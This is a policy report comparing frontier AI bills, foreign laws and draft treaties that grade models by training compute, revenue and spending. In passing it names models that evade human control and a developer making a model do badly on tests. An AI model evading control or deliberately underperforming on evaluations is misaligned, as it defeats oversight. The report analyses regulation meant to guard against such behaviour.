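On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked version of its frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill divided the draft's upper tier in two and added a spending test. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
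|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue over 36 months | Any amount | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | Any amount | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Transparency reports and incident reports | Safety framework, yearly audit, yearly registration, fees, summaries of risks from internal use | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

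A company works out its tier on the first day of each month, and its affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the totals. But the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition might leave out a subsidiary that the company owns directly, though a drafter could easily fix it.

The lowest tier is stricter than its state counterparts. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about any incident that puts lives in imminent danger. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The maximum civil penalty in all three tiers is $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, whereas California and New York don't fine developers in their lower tier.

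A large developer's framework must cover all of the developer's frontier models and meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The states require a framework to address certain subjects but mostly let the developer decide how strict to be. The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. A privately held company that registers must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and a company that operates a frontier model without registering faces a penalty of $10,000 a day.

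#### What the verification organization does

At the top tier, an independent verification organization judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. It must report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the organization then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the corrections would be enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the organization must issue another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

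Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its size and likelihood. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll on a simple reading is ten deaths, so a model likely to save a hundred lives through medical research would pass. Many people would want a much stricter standard for disasters on that scale. The bill also doesn't specify how to compare deaths with economic benefits, so two competent organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

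The bill requires a developer to describe what it has done or intends to do about the corrections the organization recommends. It does not directly require the developer to make them, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some mandatory.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports this part of the bill. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the idea of competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Under the bill, a verifier could lose its license if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, but it would be protected from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes those models cause. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Losing the license would therefore be the main penalty for careless work.

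#### The case for grading by size

Supporters say the tiers keep the burden off small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, argued that the law should not regulate every AI developer the same way and that the bill focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Obernolte's office released a statement with a similar argument for tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development.

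The spending test also reduced the duties of some sizable companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a verification organization under the June draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company is a large developer but not a very large one, so it needs only the yearly compliance audit.

### A company with no revenue and $3 billion in spending

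Suppose an investor-funded company has spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years, three times the figure for the middle tier, but has no revenue. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that meets "both" the spending and revenue tests, so the company doesn't qualify, and wouldn't even if it had spent $30 billion. It is in the lowest tier if it has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations, and in no tier otherwise.

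The company would have to report serious incidents whether or not it released a model, and publish a transparency report if it did release one. It would not have to write a safety framework, undergo an audit, register, or send the government summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The last exemption matters most here, because a laboratory with no products may be using its best models only in-house.

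But the gap is narrower than under the state laws. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months is about $1.4 million a month, so a modest subscription business would move the company into the middle tier. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after the law's enactment if that came later. The bill also doesn't define gross revenue. If interest counts, a company with $1 billion in the bank at 4% would reach $50 million in 15 months on interest alone.

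The table compares four possible developers of Model B.

| Developer of Model B | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion in AI spending over three years | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
| $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years | Lower tier | Lower tier | Middle tier |
| Retail chain with $600 million in yearly sales; $440 million in AI spending | Upper tier | Upper tier | Lowest tier |
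| $10 billion in yearly revenue; $15 billion in AI spending over three years | Upper tier | Upper tier | Top tier |

The FRONTIER Act handles the second and third companies more sensibly than the states do, by putting the serious AI laboratory above the retailer. Dropping the revenue test from the middle tier and keeping the $1 billion spending test would fix the first case better than changing "both" to "either". The "either" wording would bring in any company with a little over $50 million in revenue that had trained one large model, including the retailer.

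### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply in all three tiers, including to a laboratory with no sales. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve assistance with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

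The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, but could issue the order first if the danger was too urgent to wait. Suppose Model B's developer received a provisional order on 1 March. It would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, so the Secretary might have only five days to replace it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on current facts.

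Until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional claims, so a model could be offline for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then have to handle the case quickly. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and justify the order.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. If Model B's developer trained Model A on Model B's text after receiving the order, the restrictions would apply to Model A too, even though it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the order would not bind an unrelated company that had already collected Model B's text and independently trained a similar model.

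Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act for other reasons. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic gave no details of the government's security concern, so it is hard to tell whether this clause would have prevented the directive.

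The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. That is largely correct when the danger is not imminent. A very large developer could release a model even if a verification organization found its precautions inadequate, unless the Secretary found an imminent risk.

### The dispute over state laws

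Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more argument than the tiers. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years if they were aimed specifically at the development of AI models. It would not have blocked laws on how people use AI or laws that apply to every industry.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum, according to ArcaMax. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that as written it would do more harm than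 good because it displaced so much state law.

The July bill covers fewer subjects. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in court. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. The consumer group Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill, according to another press release on Capitol Releases.

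However, the July bill has no expiration date, and its preemption would begin immediately, before the duties that replace state law. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework, so California's current requirement would lapse long before the federal one started. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed the first verification organization that same day, very large developers, the top tier, would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. ARI expects the market for verification organizations to take years to develop.

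The wording of the preemption clause is also broader than its purpose. The part on incident reporting covers incidents "involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to require Model A's developer to report stolen weights, even though the federal bill would not require such a report. ARI similarly worried that courts might apply the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. But because the ban is on "new" obligations, states could argue that existing laws survive, though the sponsors plainly intend the opposite.

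Supporters want one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork". So far the differences are small, because the three state laws use the same thresholds and impose most of the same duties. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can manage three similar sets of reports. The case for a national standard would be stronger if other states passed conflicting laws, and Congress could then override only the conflicting parts.

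### The stalled Senate talks

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce it the following week. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the federal government could have blocked unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

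What appears to be the same bill, from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, was still far from a deal by 9 October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had also blocked attempts that month to speed two other AI safety bills through the Senate.

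Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Three bills without preemption

In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Most importantly, the bill no longer displaces stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious bills now before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The other two also leave stronger state laws in place.

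Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Theirs is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Utah Republican. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy said companies should have to show they have done the necessary work before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

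The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them, and could require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The tiers discussed so far depend on what a developer has already built, spent or earned, whereas this rule would address the pace of development. That pace would be hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for automated research.

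Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem. But the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would control releases most strictly, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is licensing, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His bill would use independent verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

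Jacobs' announcement of the SAFE AI Act refers to "frontier models" but gives no compute or revenue threshold. Hashim and colleagues compared the three bills by who tests the models and who can block them, but described no tiers. The definition of a covered model matters more in these bills than in a disclosure law. If MONITOR adopted the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, Model B would need approval before release and Model A would not, even if Model A were better at designing pathogens.

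### Prospects in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had hoped for a committee vote that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

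This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which should help bills that leave state laws in place, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the FRONTIER Act. If Obernolte returns as a sponsor, they will have to settle whether the federal rules replace the state ones.

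## How do other governments and draft treaties grade advanced models?

South Korea brought a national law on advanced models into force while Congress debated its bills. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP that American lawmakers favor. China has binding rules for AI services but only guidance on grading risk. The British government has not yet introduced the law it promised in 2024. Several draft treaties go much further than any government and would ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

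### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. But the European Union's duties for systemic-risk models had already applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

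The duties apply to "high-performance AI", which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total. Their operators may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users, covering the system's whole life. According to the law firm Baker Botts, drafts of the detailed rules would also require operators to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The drafts extended these duties to systems that officials otherwise designate as frontier or high-risk, which could cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

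A separate category, "high-impact AI", depends on how a system is used. The list in CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes software that assesses schoolchildren and software that public bodies use to check people's qualifications. Operators must have a plan for protecting users, a way for a person to intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also make an effort to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Operators can ask the ministry to confirm whether their product is high-impact.

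The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can belong to both categories. An exam-marking program built on Model A would be only high-impact, while the same program built on Model B would also be high-performance. The Korean threshold does not depend on revenue, so a startup that had trained Model B and sold nothing would have the full safety duties in South Korea but not in California, New York or Illinois.

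The decree sets the threshold, so the government can change it without amending the Act. Ministry notices rank below the decree and specify what to document and when to file it. Guidelines rank below the notices and provide checklists and sample forms, but they are not binding.

Korean civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", partly because of its narrow definitions, while companies said it would make them less competitive, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The government still kept the decree largely as drafted. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticized the compute threshold as blunt and called for officials to judge how systems perform. That approach would suit exam-marking software, whose mistakes an inspector can count, but it is harder to apply to a new frontier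 model because its most dangerous abilities may not have been measured yet.

### China's guidance on grading

Developers of large models in China must file with the authorities before offering products, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, so the developers of Models A and B would probably both have to file. China also issued a national standard for generative AI services in April 2025, which restricts training on copyrighted works without permission. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's translators doubted that officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models often.

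Grading by risk appears in a separate, non-binding document, China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its first version, published in September 2024, sorted dangers by type, including the misuse of dual-use technology and AI that escapes human control. DLA Piper (2024) noted that the framework, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not set risk levels with duties for each. But this version recommended that China start grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and register those whose computing and reasoning capacity had reached "a certain threshold".

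Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a technical document of the national standards committee for information security, and one of its stated aims is "exploring risk grading methods". It includes a risk-grading rubric that each sector's regulator can adapt, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. A health regulator and a financial regulator could therefore grade the same model differently, which makes the Chinese rubric more like the EU's risk classes for uses than its tiers for models.

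The new version also added a principle on preventing the loss of human control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). Grading by sector does not fit this danger well, because a model that evades its developer's control could cause harm in any sector, or before anyone puts it to use.

The framework could still shape later rules. Alibaba, Huawei and many of the country's leading technical institutes helped write it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might become a foundation for policy. For now, it contains no figure that the developer of Model B could compare with its own compute.

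### Treaties that would ban large training runs

Researchers were proposing international limits on compute by 2023. *Taking control* (2023) described three bands of training runs, with governments forbidding the largest, regulating those in the middle and leaving the rest alone. It suggested starting the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

The most detailed draft so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI, if built with current methods, to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It has three bands:

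- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to the coalition's technical body, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause.
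- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, unless the technical body makes an exception for something like self-driving cars or medical technology.

Model A is at more than six times the limit and Model B at 210 times, so nobody could train either. A developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model like Model A on at most 2.4 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as Model A had.

If the developers had finished both models before the treaty took effect, people could keep using them. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which is about 240 billion tokens for Model A and 33 billion for Model B. The one-billion-token retraining run from the biosafety section would need no approval, so the treaty would do little to stop someone from removing Model A's safeguards. This is consistent with the treaty's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence more than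 the misuse of existing models.

#### Why MIRI chose these numbers

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because they don't know how much compute is dangerous and think that setting it too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under the ban. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

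MIRI's limit is ten times lower than the one in Gladstone AI's example, so Mowshowitz's objection to banning models like those already in use is stronger against MIRI's proposal. However, MIRI would let people keep the models they have.

Better training methods would also make any fixed compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Model A after about 20 months. Their treaty would therefore restrict research into better methods too, though they admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea.

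The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, which is faster than passing a statute. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

#### Comparing the drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give compute thresholds. The table applies those thresholds to Models A and B.

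| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Legal | Illegal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Legal without a license | Needs a license |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Legal without a license | Needs a license |

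The limits for the ban differ by a factor of a thousand, and some earlier suggestions were lower still. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed such proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Because the range is so wide, the figures seem to reflect judgments about how much risk to accept more than measurements of where danger begins.

Two of the drafts also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues, whose licensing figures match ControlAI's, would ban any cluster above 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100 chips at their peak. Model B's developer could get a license to train the model but could not use the 100,000-chip cluster from the first section. On the largest legal cluster, training would take about 20 months instead of two. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, just above the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster.

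#### Finding hidden chips

A ban works only if inspectors can find the chips. MIRI's draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Koopmanschap and Barten thought that governments could monitor known facilities and track new chips, since so few companies make them. They were much less hopeful about finding chips already hidden. Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its large cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

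Running at 40% of peak speed, that container would exceed MIRI's limit in less than ten months, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed it in three days. The hidden site would need eight years to reach the 10^27 limit in the two more permissive drafts. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it would also allow models that MIRI considers far too dangerous.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which takes MIRI's draft as its model, warns that enforcement would be harder still if someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous system. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, even on small clusters. This is a good argument for acting early. But Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, so they also propose a gradual route, starting with transparency and confidence-building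 measures.

### The delayed British bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July, but a year later it had not published a bill. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that the government may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies.

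One proposal would create a regulator for models above 10^26 FLOP or, in an alternative version, for any model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. The fixed threshold would cover Model B, but the relative one would stop covering it once someone had trained a model with more than 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. A relative threshold would not need updating, but using one means assuming that a model becomes safe enough to ignore when larger ones appear.

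Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a UK government spokesperson conceded in September 2026 that existing law might not always be enough. The AI minister then announced a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

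The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The first of ten gaps listed in its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests advanced models but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

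On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They include no tiers or thresholds. Six days later his Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds also rejected mandatory outside testing before release and warned that Britain could lose access to American models if it tightened its rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Losing access is a real risk for a country with a fairly small market, but it is a weaker reason to avoid reporting duties, since the same companies already report to regulators in the EU and California.

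The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, recommended keeping thresholds and other technical details largely out of any future UK Act on AI. Parliament would delegate them to authorities with enough expertise and money, which could set them in secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under an Act. South Korea similarly puts its compute threshold in a decree. Smith's complaint about the cybersecurity amendment suggests that a UK bill would need to define the threshold's role carefully. Parliament could leave the number to regulations but still state in the Act what the threshold is for and which powers apply above it.

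## How well do compute and spending thresholds sort models by risk?

Most laws, bills and draft treaties on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models or developers they cover, sometimes together with revenue or spending. The aim is to single out dangerous models. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so researchers compare thresholds with general capability, or with particular skills such as hacking. A threshold can produce false positives, which put harmless models in a tier with heavy duties, and false negatives, which leave dangerous models out.

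### The 2024 debate

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), based on three correlations. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, a measure of their errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can put them to worse uses and rely on them more. None of these correlations is exact, and Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

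Compute was preferred as a threshold for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test, but with a given training method it can't cut compute without weakening the model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies.

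Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates.

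Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

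The Falcon comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. The formula in the first section gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as for a 180-billion-parameter model trained on about 670 billion tokens.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role they intended for thresholds. This is a good answer on false positives, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold runs some tests and can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. But the reply is weak on false negatives, since the threshold gives nobody a reason to test a model that falls below it.

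### Compute and capability since 2025

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart, differ by almost nine points on it.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 125.8 |
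| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Neither | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Neither | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Both | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Both | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Neither | 149.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 161.0 |

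DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. It also scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk for GPT-4 and not for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The scores have margins of error of several points, and the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. A separate Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, a sixth of the figure in the table. This lower estimate is below the American threshold, while the table's figure is above it.

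Compute ranks models better when they are of a similar age. Epoch AI estimated models' compute from their benchmark scores and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close. However, the analysis left out reasoning models and relied on models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

The most capable models may still be those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early defense of thresholds, argued that this had consistently been true of frontier language models. Outsiders can't easily check whether it holds in 2026, because the leading developers don't publish the figures. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model was trained with about 10^27 FLOP, based on the likely size of the company's computing clusters. If that is right, the strongest models are still well above a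 10^26 threshold. But compute alone does not make a model one of the most capable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals.

### How many models exceed each threshold

By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's separate list for 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

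*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and projected 165 by the end of 2028. Its yearly growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026, or roughly two for each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit in August.

Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment and how many companies kept up with the leader. It projected over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 81 by the end of 2028.

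Rapid growth in the number of models above the thresholds is a bigger problem for the EU than for the American states. A company with ten models above 10^26 operations is still one frontier developer in California, but the EU requires a notification and a risk assessment for each new model.

### How long a 10^26 threshold keeps its meaning

MIRI's treaty draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but researchers disagree widely about the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated it by separating the effect of compute from the effect of time:

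capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b

The number 0.168 comes from families of Llama models that Meta trained with the same methods, so the models differed mostly in compute. The term b represents the quality of the methods, and it rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates from 1 to 50.

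Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an older estimate of 2.8-fold a year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end.

Suppose a government set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because of what a model trained with that much compute could do at the time. If the compute needed for the same capabilities falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer can match that model with 10^26 / r^t FLOP.

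| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until Model A's 6.3 × 10^24 is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 30 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 19 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 14 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, so the last column corresponds roughly to late 2026. The bottom row is hard to believe over three years, because 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP is only enough to retrain Model A on about a billion tokens. The decline in the top row looks more like a minimum. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 by seven points 21 months later with less than a sixth of the compute, and that reduction alone implies that the required compute fell nearly threefold a year.

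*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect small models to weaken the thresholds more slowly. It attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute increases: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers with little compute would gain less from both. But, as Ho points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from them to 10^23.

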